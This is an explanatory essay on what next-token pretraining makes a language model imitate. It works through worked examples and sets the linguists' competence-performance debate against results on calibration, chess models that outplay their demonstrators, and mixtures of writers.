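# What a Pretrained Language Model Imitates and Whether It Can Exceed the People It Learned From

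## What next-token training does and what counts as exceeding a demonstrator

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each thing that could come next. Developers train such models on very large collections of text, such as web pages, books, news articles, code and forum threads, most of it written by people. These writers differ in skill, contradict one another and make mistakes. The first and longest stage of training rewards a model only for predicting what they wrote. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way imitates one writer, the whole population of writers with their errors, or the knowledge behind the writing. They also disagree about whether it can become better at anything than the people whose text it learned from.

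### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the conditional distribution, "conditional" because they depend on the preceding text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

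Next-token training compares these numbers with the word that follows in the text. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it continues with "that". It would be zero if the model had put all its probability on the right word. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss and repeats this over an enormous number of positions. At each position the model receives the text as its author wrote it, regardless of what the model predicted earlier. Nobody has to label the text by hand because the document already contains the correct next word.

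The loss does not measure whether a continuation is true. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" appear a hundred times in the training text, and sixty writers continue with "Canberra" (correct) and forty with "Sydney" (wrong). A model that gives "Canberra" a probability p, and "Sydney" the rest, has an average loss of −(0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)). The loss is 0.98 at p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at p = 0.6, so the model with the lowest loss reproduces the writers' split, including the mistake. A demonstrator is a person or system whose output a model learns to predict in this way, so each of the hundred writers is a demonstrator.

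To get text out of the model, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Most programs let the user reshape the probabilities first with a setting called the temperature. The network's last step turns a raw score u for each token into a probability proportional to exp(u). With temperature τ, the probability becomes proportional to exp(u/τ) instead. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for their four words:

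| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 almost always yields the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin point out that always taking the top token gives generic, repetitive text, while sampling at temperature 1 picks enough rare tokens to produce some weird sentences. Temperature can also matter a great deal for questions with a right answer. The model that learned the Australian split will produce "Sydney" four times in ten at temperature 1 and practically never at a temperature near 0. If sixty of the hundred writers had put "Sydney", a temperature near 0 would produce "Sydney" nearly every time.

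### The pretrained model and the assistant

A pretrained model, also called a base model, has had next-token training on a large body of text and no later training. It continues documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was made by their employer, Anthropic. The text is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference.

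Products such as ChatGPT and Claude are pretrained models that developers have trained further. In instruction tuning, developers keep the cross-entropy loss but change the data to instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses is better, and developers use reinforcement learning or a similar method to make the preferred kind more likely.

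The first of these stages is still imitation. Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that it only gives more weight to one set of demonstrators, the paid raters who write the responses. Because those raters are seldom experts, he suspects this can make the model lose some of the niche information that experts put into the original text. Preference alignment differs because its goal depends on how people rate responses rather than how they write them.

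Claims about next-token training apply to the pretrained model, but ChatGPT and Claude have also gone through later stages of training. If a chatbot solves a problem that no one whose writing it trained on could solve, those later stages may be the cause, so the feat alone is poor evidence about imitation. Helpful answers in a chat format also do not prove that later training produced the ability behind them, because a pretrained model can already act as a crude assistant if someone writes the prompt as a dialogue, perhaps with a few sample conversations in front (fourteen, in one early case that Marks and colleagues cite).

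### Why matching people looks like a ceiling

People write or play with many aims, such as answering a question correctly, making a good song or winning. Pretraining has a single objective, which is to match the distribution of what those people produced. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) observes that one might therefore expect the model to do, at best, as well as an expert. The Australian example gives this expectation some support, because it is hard to see how a model rewarded for copying a 40 per cent error rate would do better.

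David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, take this view. They grant that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but argue that the approach in isolation "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence". The newsletter One Percent Rule quotes this sentence and interprets it to mean that imitation had reached its limit, but that interpretation omits "in isolation" and "likely". Silver and Sutton's claim also covers more than the pretrained model, since they include fine-tuning on expert examples and on human preferences in the same era of human data.

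Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, took the opposite view in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He conceded that a system that learns to predict what people do seems able only to copy them. But he said one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, and the model might extrapolate to such a person even if none exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people, because predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it.

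A model needs some grasp of multiplication to predict the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28, as Marks and colleagues remark. Sutskever went further and argued that a model could imitate a person wiser than anyone who ever wrote, but he offered no measurements to support this.

The training rule determines how developers score a model but leaves open what happens inside the network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this to evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction, although people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about either. In its example from a real model, Claude predicts where a line of text will break by representing the relevant quantities as helices in a six-dimensional space and, in effect, rotating the helices to compare them. This is good evidence that a next-token predictor need not be a table of word frequencies.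 It doesn't directly show whether a model can exceed the people it learned from, because an elaborate mechanism could still produce output no better than theirs.

Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on the moves of human players rated no higher than 1000, and at a temperature close to 0 the models played at a rating of around 1500. In a footnote, they limit their claim to what models gain from cross-entropy training and set aside the later training of chatbots, so the result addresses whether a model can exceed its demonstrators through imitation alone.

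People in this debate mean different things by surpassing humans. Zhang and colleagues mean doing better than the best player in the training data. Sutskever meant a mind far more capable than any person's, while Silver and Sutton's "superhuman intelligence" is vaguer than either. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a model can surpass humans and both be right, if they are answering different questions.

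### Four standards

Cunningham distinguishes four possible meanings of "superhuman". Suppose m people answer a set of questions with numerical answers. For each question, let a be the correct answer, hᵢ the answer of person i, and c the answer of the computer model. Errors are squared, and E is the average over all the questions or a chosen subset.

| Standard (Cunningham's label) | The model's error is no greater than | Formula |
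|---|---|---|
| Average person (weak) | the average of the people's errors | E[(a − c)²] ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Crowd (medium) | the error of the people's averaged answer | E[(a − c)²] ≤ E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] |
| Best person (strong) | the error of the single best person | E[(a − c)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Best person per question (super-strong) | the error left when the best person for each question answers it | E[(a − c)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] |

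A tie passes under these formulas; to exceed people in the ordinary sense, the model's error has to be strictly lower. (Cunningham's post prints the last formula with the square outside the minimum, but his gloss, "error of best human by question", only makes sense with the square inside.)

Three people and two questions are enough to pull the standards apart. Let the correct answers be 20 and 40.

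| | First question (20) | Second question (40) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 21 | 42 | 2.5 |
| Ben | 25 | 41 | 13 |
| Cara | 26 | 43 | 22.5 |
| Averaged answer | 24 | 42 | 10 |

The average person's error is (2.5 + 13 + 22.5)/3, or about 12.7. The crowd's error is 10, and Ann, the best person, has an error of 2.5. For the last standard, Ann answers the first question and Ben answers the second. Each is off by 1, so the error is 1.

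A model that answers 23 and 41 has an error of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so it beats the average person and the crowd but loses to Ann. Ann also beats the average person and the crowd, so a model can pass those two standards without doing better than every person. Another model answers 20 and 42, for an error of 2. It beats Ann overall and so passes the best-person standard, but it fails the last standard because someone free to choose whom to ask each question would have asked Ben the second one.

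In this example everybody guesses too high, so averaging does little good. If Cara had erred by the same amounts in the other direction, answering 14 and 37, every individual error would be the same size and three of the four thresholds would stay the same. But the averaged answers would be exactly 20 and 40, and the crowd's error would drop from 10 to 0. The model that answered 20 and 42 would still be more accurate than the best person, but it would now be less accurate than the crowd. As Cunningham notes, nobody can rank the second and third standards in general, because which is harder depends on whether people's errors cancel.

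The same arithmetic shows that the label "super-strong" is slightly overstated. A model that answered 21 and 40 would have an error of 0.5, lower than the error of 1 from taking the best person's answer to each question, but the crowd would still beat it. In every case, the average-person standard is the easiest of the four, and the per-question standard is at least as hard as the best-person standard.

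Squared error suits numbers, but much of what a language model produces is not numerical. "Canberra" and "Sydney", for example, have no average. When answers are distinct, the natural substitute for the crowd's average is a vote, in which the most common answer wins. Zhang and colleagues likewise replace error with a reward for each output, and they define transcendence as the model earning a higher average reward than the best single expert. This is the best-person standard with a strict inequality. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the first three standards and considers the fourth the interesting one. He proposes five mechanisms, ranging from cancelling noise to exploiting tacit knowledge.

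### When people write the answer key

All four formulas contain a, the correct answer, which somebody has to supply. In many tests of AI systems, that person is an annotator, whom the researchers pay or ask to label data or judge outputs. The gold label is the one the test treats as correct, often an expert's label or a majority vote. Cunningham warns that where human labels serve as the ground truth, we would not know when a machine had surpassed us.

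Suppose annotators label a thousand photographs "dog" or "no dog", get fifty wrong, and their labels become the answer key for a test. A model that classified every photograph correctly would score 95 per cent, while one that had learned to repeat all the annotators' mistakes would score 100. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the lower-scoring model was more accurate.

Whether a photograph shows a dog depends on what was in front of the camera, but in some other tasks the right answer depends on human judgment. A sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, and in content moderation (deciding which posts break a platform's rules) the right answer is typically whatever a majority of paid raters or a senior employee decides. Cunningham concludes that a model can surpass people at moderation only in the weaker senses. He allows for exceptions in language, such as the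 grammatical sentence made up entirely of the word "buffalo", which hardly anyone can parse without a hint but a model might.

Yet published results sometimes put a model above the "human baseline" on tests of this kind. Cunningham offers two explanations. The model may be more consistent than people, who vary from one to the next. Or the baseline may come from amateurs and the gold labels from experts, so that the model agrees with the experts more often than the amateurs do. Both are real achievements, but neither shows that the model knows something the experts don't. This problem comes up constantly when models are compared with annotators.

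When a label records a fact, a tester can establish that fact in another way. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of dogs, so that the tester knows what was there without asking an annotator, or blurring existing photographs whose content is already clear. People may misidentify what the blurred photographs show, but the tester still knows the right answer, so a model could score higher than they do. Games don't need annotators, because the rules determine who won. Zhang and colleagues rated their chess models by playing them against Stockfish, a chess program.

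## Competence and performance: the linguists' dispute over what a record of speech shows

People who know English perfectly well still abandon sentences halfway, lose track of their subjects and pick the wrong verb. Linguists were arguing long before language models existed about whether a recording of such speech shows what the speakers know or only what they happened to say that day, and they have never agreed. The dispute now extends to language models, which learn from a far larger record of language use.

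### Chomsky's ideal speaker

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it, which is affected by limited memory and lapses of attention. He wanted linguistics to be mainly a theory of competence, so he imagined "an ideal speaker-listener, in a completely homogeneous speech-community", who knows the language perfectly and never makes mistakes. Only for such a person would performance reflect competence exactly.

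The linguist Roni Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, illustrates the gap between competence and performance with the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran". The bee stung the dog, the dog bit the cat, the cat chased the mouse, and the mouse ran. English allows clauses to nest like this, and a reader can work the sentence out with a pencil, but almost everyone gets lost on a first hearing. On Chomsky's account, the listener knows the rule but has run out of memory. He explains slips in speaking the same way. Someone who says "The key to the cabinets were missing" has let the nearby plural decide the verb, and will usually correct it on a second look.

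A child learning English hears only performance, including false starts, and has to work out the underlying system, or competence, from it. Chomsky pointed out that the linguist faces the same problem. He explained the child's success by proposing that children are born with tight restrictions on what a grammar can be, known as universal grammar, so a modest amount of messy evidence is enough. A pretrained model also learns from messy evidence, but its evidence is written and there is much more of it. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, puts the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 500 billion tokens.

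In 1986 Chomsky added another pair of terms. An I-language (I for "internal") is the system in one person's mind. An E-language (E for "external") is a language in the everyday sense, shared by a whole community. Chomsky thought only I-languages deserved scientific study and dismissed E-languages as "mere artifacts". He noted that some German dialects are very close to Dutch ones but unintelligible to speakers of other German dialects, so the border between the two languages depends as much on politics as on grammar.

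I-language corresponds roughly to competence, but E-language differs from performance. Performance consists of particular utterances, including any errors in them. An E-language is the set of conventions that a community's utterances mostly follow, so a single slip of the tongue doesn't change it.

### Labov and Hymes

William Labov, who pioneered the statistical study of how people in cities talk, rejected most of this. In *Some Observations on the Foundation of Linguistics*, he argued that a language belongs to the speech community and that one person's speech makes sense only against that background. He also thought that linguists can learn about competence only by studying performance. He argued that separating the two starts an infinite regress. If performance has its own rules, speakers must know those rules too, so the rules form a further competence, which needs its own rules of performance.

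The regress argument works against only part of Chomsky's account. Choosing a polite form of address probably involves a rule that speakers know, but running out of memory in the middle of the sentence about the mouse involves no rule, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Labov's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Chomsky's followers studied competence by asking whether sentences sounded right, and theorists often asked themselves, so the same person produced both the theory and the data. Labov proposed that when judgments conflict, linguists should disregard those of people who know the theoretical issues. Ordinary speakers aren't fully reliable either. In *Some principles of linguistic methodology*, Labov reported that people claim to hear differences between words that they don't make when they talk, and fail to notice differences that they make regularly. Judging a sentence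 is therefore also a kind of performance, and people make errors in it.

Labov also disputed how much of the record was error. *The linguistic consequences of being a lame* describes everyday vernacular speech as well formed and systematic, because a group of speakers polices it closely. Much of what outsiders hear as mistakes follows rules. His *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence* (1972) disputes the work of educational psychologists who had cited sentences such as "They mine" to conclude that poor Black children barely had a language. Labov showed that speakers of this dialect drop "is" and "are" only where standard English allows a contraction. They can say "They mine" because standard English allows "They're mine", but they can't drop the verb at the end of "That's what they is" because standard English doesn't allow "That's what they're". The psychologists had also marked down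 "In the tree" as an answer to "Where is the squirrel?", although everyone answers questions that way.

The same article describes an interview that failed to show what a child could do. Leon, an eight-year-old in Harlem, answered an interviewer's questions with little more than "Nope". For the next session the interviewer brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor and made it clear that no topic was off limits. This time Leon competed for the chance to talk. Labov distrusted the split between competence and performance, yet his argument here depends on something very like it, since he infers from the second session that Leon's short answers in the first were due to the situation rather than a lack of ability.

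The anthropologist Dell Hymes widened "competence" to include knowing when to talk, to whom and in what tone, as well as grammar, and called this communicative competence. He asked whether a sentence is grammatical, whether people can process it, whether it suits the occasion and whether anyone actually says it. The sentence about the mouse passes only the first test. Chomsky later wrote of a "pragmatic competence" alongside the grammatical kind. If a language model gives "Dear Sir" a higher probability at the top of a letter to a bank than in a message to a friend, it has learned something that Hymes would count as competence and that Chomsky in 1965 would have left out of the grammar.

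### Whether models track the wrong thing

The philosopher Gabe Dupre argued in 2021 that theoretical linguists can learn little from language models. Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching performance, and Dupre holds that performance differs greatly from competence. Grindrod reports two of his examples, "You're going where?" and "Had lunch at Franky's earlier". Both are ordinary, but a grammar that covered them would have to be far more complicated, so many theorists treat them as learned exceptions. Linguists also draw on evidence from other languages, the brain and evolution, none of which plays any part in a model's training. Dupre concedes that a model could in principle acquire humanlike rules from performance alone, but he thinks it would be surprising.

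Millière (2024) gives the best reply to Dupre's argument in *Language Models as Models of Language*. The argument succeeds only if the gap between competence and performance is as wide as Chomsky's school believes, and many linguists deny that it is. Part of the case for a wide gap was the claim that nobody could learn a grammar from exposure alone. Models that learn a good deal of grammar from text weaken that claim, and with it Dupre's premise.

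Dupre's gap also includes both sentences that speakers stand by, such as "Had lunch at Franky's earlier", and sentences they often want to take back, such as "The key to the cabinets were missing". Only errors of the second kind bear on whether a model can do better than its demonstrators. A model that reproduces the sentence about Franky's is speaking English as people speak it, even if the sentence is inconvenient for a theory of syntax.

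Katzir objects that language models lack two distinctions that people have. One is the distinction between competence and performance. A person who misreads a nested sentence can try again with more time, but Katzir wrote of language models in 2023 that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy quote this passage in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). They take him to mean that the model's parameters and the preceding text completely determine its next-word probabilities, so extra time would not improve them.

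That is true of a single prediction. But Hu and Levy note that a model's errors may disappear when the prompt includes a few examples or when the model writes out some reasoning before it answers. Writing out the reasoning lets the model do more computation on the question, much as taking notes gives a reader more memory. Katzir could answer that the added words are a new input and that each prediction is still fixed. The reader's notes are also a new input, though, and nobody concludes from them that the reader didn't know the rule.

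The other missing distinction, according to Katzir, is between what is correct and what is likely. He gives an example of every combination:

| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kim danced | The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded |
| Incorrect | The key to the cabinets were missing | The a dog saw |

People can distinguish whether a sentence is grammatical from how probable it is, but Katzir says language models can't, because they only output probabilities. He thinks the distinction extends well beyond grammar, to art, moral judgment and science, and finds its implications for the role of language models in society worrying.

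Linguists who test language models can partly separate grammatical correctness from probability by using minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature. The probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on how rare its words are, so a correct sentence with rare words will score below many incorrect sentences with common ones. Comparing "Every child has studied" with "Every child have studied" removes most of that effect, and the remaining difference is largely grammatical. This method works only if most writers get the construction right, because otherwise the incorrect sentence would score higher.

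Katzir's premise also supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. A model does output only probabilities, but some of them are for words like "ungrammatical" and "wrong". Text contains people's verdicts on sentences as well as the sentences, and a model has to predict both. A model that reliably assigns a high probability to the verdict "wrong" after "The key to the cabinets were missing" can distinguish ungrammatical sentences from improbable ones, at least where people have written enough about the difference.

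Katzir also argues that a scientist looks for the hypothesis H that minimizes |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length of the hypothesis and |D:H| is the length of the data when compressed using H. The second term is the cross-entropy loss, because an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. A word with a probability of 0.44, for example, takes about 1.2 bits. Katzir says that training a language model minimizes |D:H| and ignores |H|, so nothing in training would favor a short rule over a long list of cases. His example is ChatGPT's failure to recognize a pattern in strings such as "abbcdd" and "aabbbccddd", where the number of a's matches the number of c's and the number of b's matches the number of d's. One chatbot's failure is weak evidence for a limit on the whole method. Training also doesn't always optimize fit to the data alone. Grindrod mentions that GPT-3's developers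 used weight decay, which discourages needless complexity by penalizing large parameter values, though it is only a crude substitute for minimizing |H|.

### Theories of language, or models of a community

Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2023 that language models are themselves theories of language, and better ones than Chomsky's. In a sentence that Millière quotes, he wrote that their success "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". His comparison is with physicists who don't know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square. They could write down a formula that covers both,

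F = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²),

and let the data choose α. A result of 0 would mean the inverse-square law. Training a network, on this view, does the same thing with billions of parameters and a vast space of possible theories.

Ramchand (2025), in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, identifies the weakness in the comparison. The physicists wrote the two candidate laws into the formula, so they know what α = 0 means. A neural network can approximate practically any function, but after training nobody can tell from its parameters which law it has learned. The physicists would have correct predictions of the force but no equation for it.

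Ramchand is right that a trained network doesn't explain anything by itself. Piantadosi's claim about learning has more support. Millière describes experiments in which Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on English and on scrambled versions of it. The models learned ordinary English best, although critics often say that such networks would learn an impossible language as readily as a human one. Language models have learned a great deal of grammar from text without anyone building it in. That doesn't show that children learn grammar the same way, since by Millière's estimate the largest models are trained on ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears.

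The philosopher Grindrod proposes that language models are scientific models of an E-language, in the way that a set of equations can model predators and prey. This avoids the question of what goes on in a speaker's mind. Conventions belong to a group and show up in use, so a system that learns the regularities in a huge record of use by many people will learn the conventions among those regularities. Chomsky objects that E-languages have arbitrary borders. Grindrod replies that economists study wages in the North of England without defining the North precisely.

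To the objection that such a system models only the texts it trained on, Grindrod replies in part that developers go on to fine-tune their models on other data, but this doesn't apply to a model that has only been pretrained. His better point is that models do well when developers test them on material from outside the training text, where a perfect copy of that text would do badly. Even so, writing is an odd sample of a community's language. Labov warned that old texts may be far removed from anything native speakers actually said, and he thought scholars had largely neglected the gap between the norms people follow in writing and the way they talk. The same caution applies to web pages and edited books. A pretrained model is at best a model of how a community writes, weighted toward its most prolific writers.

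Hu and Levy suggest that a language model's competence is the information in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, and its performance is how it responds to a prompt. To find out whether the two differ, they tested six models on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. For grammar, they used 735 minimal pairs, checking whether each model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability and also asking it which sentence was better, or whether a given sentence was good English. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the better score, and the less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the grammar. This weakens Leon's first interview and some of Katzir's evidence from 2023, which came from asking ChatGPT which of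 two sentences was better.

Their models were small by later standards, and only one of the six was a next-word predictor with no instruction tuning or other later training. Millière adds that the contrast isn't quite the one linguists draw. He sees a closer parallel in a network that has a circuit for the right computation but in which another circuit sometimes determines the output.

The word "competence" is also ambiguous here. A pretrained model's string probabilities are its estimate of what people will write, mistakes included. If those probabilities are the model's competence, it is competence at predicting other people's performance. A model could have this competence in full and still assign a substantial probability to "were" after "The key to the cabinets", because writers sometimes make that mistake.

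### Three candidate targets

Given these disputes, the target of next-token training could be described as an idealized speaker who never makes mistakes, one actual speaker with that person's habits and errors, or the combined output of a population.

A small example shows how they differ. Suppose a hundred people each write the same number of sentences that begin "The key to the cabinets" and continue with "was" or "were". Ninety are careful and write "were" 2 per cent of the time, while the other ten are in a hurry and write it 30 per cent of the time. In the pooled text, 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 4.8 per cent, of the sentences have "were". The last column gives the average loss on that text for a model that used each set of probabilities.

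| Target | "was" | "were" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized speaker | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| One careful writer | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.207 |
| One hurried writer | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.397 |
| The population's output | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.193 |

The population's probabilities give the lowest loss, although none of the hundred writes "were" 4.8 per cent of the time. The idealized speaker's probabilities give the highest, because they assign no chance to a word that sometimes appears. The formula for the loss has no term for who wrote a word or for what the writer would have put on a second look. Context can narrow the population. If the earlier sentences are full of slips, the writer is probably one of the hurried ten, and the best prediction moves towards 30 per cent. With enough context, the best prediction comes close to the probabilities of one actual speaker, slips included.

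The loss specifies only the population's output, and a model can arrive at those probabilities in more than one way. One model might keep a table of how often "was" and "were" follow each phrase. Another might represent the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb, and also that a plural noun in between sometimes leads people to make errors. Their losses would be equal on phrases that both have seen many times. But if "The label on the crates" is new to both, only the rule helps predict the verb. Since text is full of new sentences, a good way to predict what a population writes is to represent something like the idealized speaker and then add the errors. In 2025 Hu and colleagues formalized this idea in a model in which a writer intends a message and sometimes makes an error in expressing it.

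There is some evidence that real models do this. Ramchand, who disputes the claim that models are theories, thinks they have to infer hidden syntactic structure to predict words as well as they do. Grindrod cites work by Manning and colleagues (2020), who found that a simple linear transformation of a model's internal representation of a sentence reveals which words depend on which. This is well beyond what a table of phrases would contain, but it doesn't show that there is an idealized speaker inside the model. A network could represent grammatical relations without marking one way of using them as correct, and a population with several dialects might require several grammars.

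Even a model that represented the rule might not follow it. At a temperature of 1, the model with the lowest loss in the example still writes "were" about 5% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it makes fewer agreement errors than any of the hundred people. This is somewhat like the way some children end up with more regular grammar than the adults they learned from.

### From grammar to facts, skill and values

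Training on flawed text could recover the truth in the same way that it recovers the grammar, to the extent that the errors are slips. Someone who knows the capital of Australia may type the wrong city, and someone who knows how to multiply may drop a digit. These writers would correct themselves on a second look, and other writers mostly make different mistakes, so the right answer remains the most common one.

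The analogy between grammatical and factual errors fails when the error is part of what people believe. Speakers determine what is grammatical, through their own judgments for Chomsky and through the community's usage for Labov, so a whole community can't be wrong about its grammar as it can about geography. If every English speaker came to say "the key to the cabinets were missing" and saw nothing wrong with it, it would be correct English. But Canberra would still be the capital of Australia even if every writer came to believe it was Sydney. When everyone who wrote the text shares a false belief, a model can't find the error by following the majority, however much text it has. It would need some other clue, such as a fact elsewhere in the text that doesn't fit the belief.

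When writers disagree about a country's capital, at most one answer is right. But when some say "They mine" and others say "They're mine", both groups may be following their own grammar correctly. A model that always produced the majority's version would remove mistakes about capitals, but it would also erase a dialect.

Weak play in chess comes partly from lapses and partly from missing knowledge. A player rated 1000 loses some games through oversights that the player would spot on a second look, much like slips of the tongue. The player loses other games because they don't know how to convert a winning endgame. Chomsky's ideal speaker knows the language perfectly because ordinary speakers already know it, and the idealization removes only their lapses. Removing a weak chess player's lapses would still leave the gaps in that player's knowledge. The chess models that outplayed the people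 they learned from therefore raise the question of how much of those players' weakness came from lapses, and how much of the missing knowledge one player could have supplied for another.

Moral philosophers disagree about whether values resemble grammar or geography. If what is right depends on what people would endorse after careful reflection, then the record of how they behave and argue is flawed evidence of it, much as speech is flawed evidence of a grammar, and an idealized human might be a sensible target for AI. If moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's endorsement, a whole society can be wrong about it, just as it can be wrong about which city is the capital of a country. Even on the first view, values don't resemble grammar closely. Labov found that in cities of a million people or more, the basic categories and rules behind variation in speech hardly differ by class, sex or age.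 Nobody has found similar agreement about abortion or the death penalty.

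## Mathematical analysis: what the best predictor of many writers outputs

In the example of the key to the cabinets, predicting with the population's mixture of "was" and "were" gave a lower loss than predicting with any single writer's habits. This can be proved briefly for any text and any group of writers.

### The lowest possible loss

Take a context x, meaning the text so far. Let q(y|x) be the fraction of the time that token y really follows x, and let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives it. The average loss after x is

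L(p) = −Σ q(y|x) ln p(y|x),

where the sum runs over every token y that ever follows x. A model that output q itself would have the loss L(q) = −Σ q(y|x) ln q(y|x). The difference between the two is

L(p) − L(q) = −Σ q(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / q(y|x)].

For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only at z = 1. Putting p/q in place of z gives

L(p) − L(q) ≥ −Σ q(y|x) [p(y|x) / q(y|x) − 1] = Σ q(y|x) − Σ p(y|x) ≥ 0.

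The last step holds because the values of q add up to 1 and the values of p add up to at most 1. So q alone has the lowest loss. In the Australian example, that minimum, L(q), is 0.67 rather than zero because the writers disagree. A model that puts 0.9 on "Canberra" is more accurate than the writers, and its loss is 0.31 higher than the minimum as a result.

The loss on a whole body of text is an average over all its contexts. A model that could set its probabilities separately for each context would reach the minimum by matching q in every one. But real networks have limited data and parameters, and adjusting one prediction changes others. The proof also doesn't determine what a model outputs in contexts that never occur in the text, because those outputs don't affect the loss.

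In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested how close real models come to the best predictor by checking whether they are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. They asked models of half a billion to about 70 billion parameters trivia and mathematics questions. They drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly, without writing out any reasoning, were nearly always calibrated. For example, answers with a 70 per cent share were right about 70 per cent of the time.

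Their explanation follows from the loss. If answers the model gave 70 per cent probability were right only 60 per cent of the time, it could lower its loss by reducing those probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. The explanation also depends on the assumption that training finds these adjustments, which is a mild one because they are simple. Calibration is only a partial check, because a model that has learned very little can still be calibrated.

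Training after pretraining often worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Across six models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on average and calibration error by 13.1 per cent. The mathematics in this section therefore describes pretrained models much better than it describes chatbots.

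### How the context picks out a writer

Many writers produced q, so it has a structure. Suppose writer i contributes a share π(i) of the text, produces the context x with probability P(x|i), and continues it with y with probability fᵢ(y|x). The probability that a passage consists of x followed by y is then Σᵢ π(i) P(x|i) fᵢ(y|x). Dividing by the total probability of x gives

q(y|x) = Σᵢ g(i|x) fᵢ(y|x), where g(i|x) = π(i) P(x|i) / Σⱼ π(j) P(x|j).

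The best predictor therefore outputs a weighted average of the writers' predictions. The weight g(i|x) is the probability that writer i wrote the context x, which follows from Bayes' rule. A prolific writer starts with a large weight, but it shrinks if the context doesn't look like that writer's work.

Suppose doctors wrote 10 per cent of the text about some drug and laypeople wrote the rest. When asked whether the drug is safe to take with alcohol, doctors are right 95 per cent of the time and laypeople 55 per cent. With no other information about the writer, the best predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.55, or 59 per cent. Now suppose the prompt uses the drug's generic name, which doctors do 60 per cent of the time and laypeople 5 per cent. Doctors are twelve times as likely to use it, so the odds that a doctor is writing rise from 1:9 to 12:9.

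| Prompt | Weight on doctors | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | 10% | 59% |
| Generic name | 57% | 78% |
| Generic name and a second, unrelated clue of the same strength | 94% | 93% |
| A misspelling four times as common among laypeople | 3% | 56% |

The model's own words also become part of the context. If it makes a mistake that laypeople make more often than doctors do, the weight on doctors falls and further mistakes become more likely.

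However expert the prompt sounds, the result can't exceed 95 per cent, because it is a weighted average of 95 and 55. This limit matters for Sutskever's proposal to ask a model what a person of exceptional wisdom would do. The formula can only move weight among people who wrote something. A prompt that describes someone wiser than all of them never occurs in the text, so the loss doesn't determine the output for it. Sutskever may still be right about what a network would do with such a prompt, but the reason would have to be how networks generalize.

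*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) uses the idea that a prompt is evidence about its source to explain why models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In its analysis, the training text is a mixture of simple random processes, and the model infers which one is producing the examples. A model could hardly represent each of millions of writers separately. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that it instead groups writers with common features into personas, and that some personas are more truthful than others.

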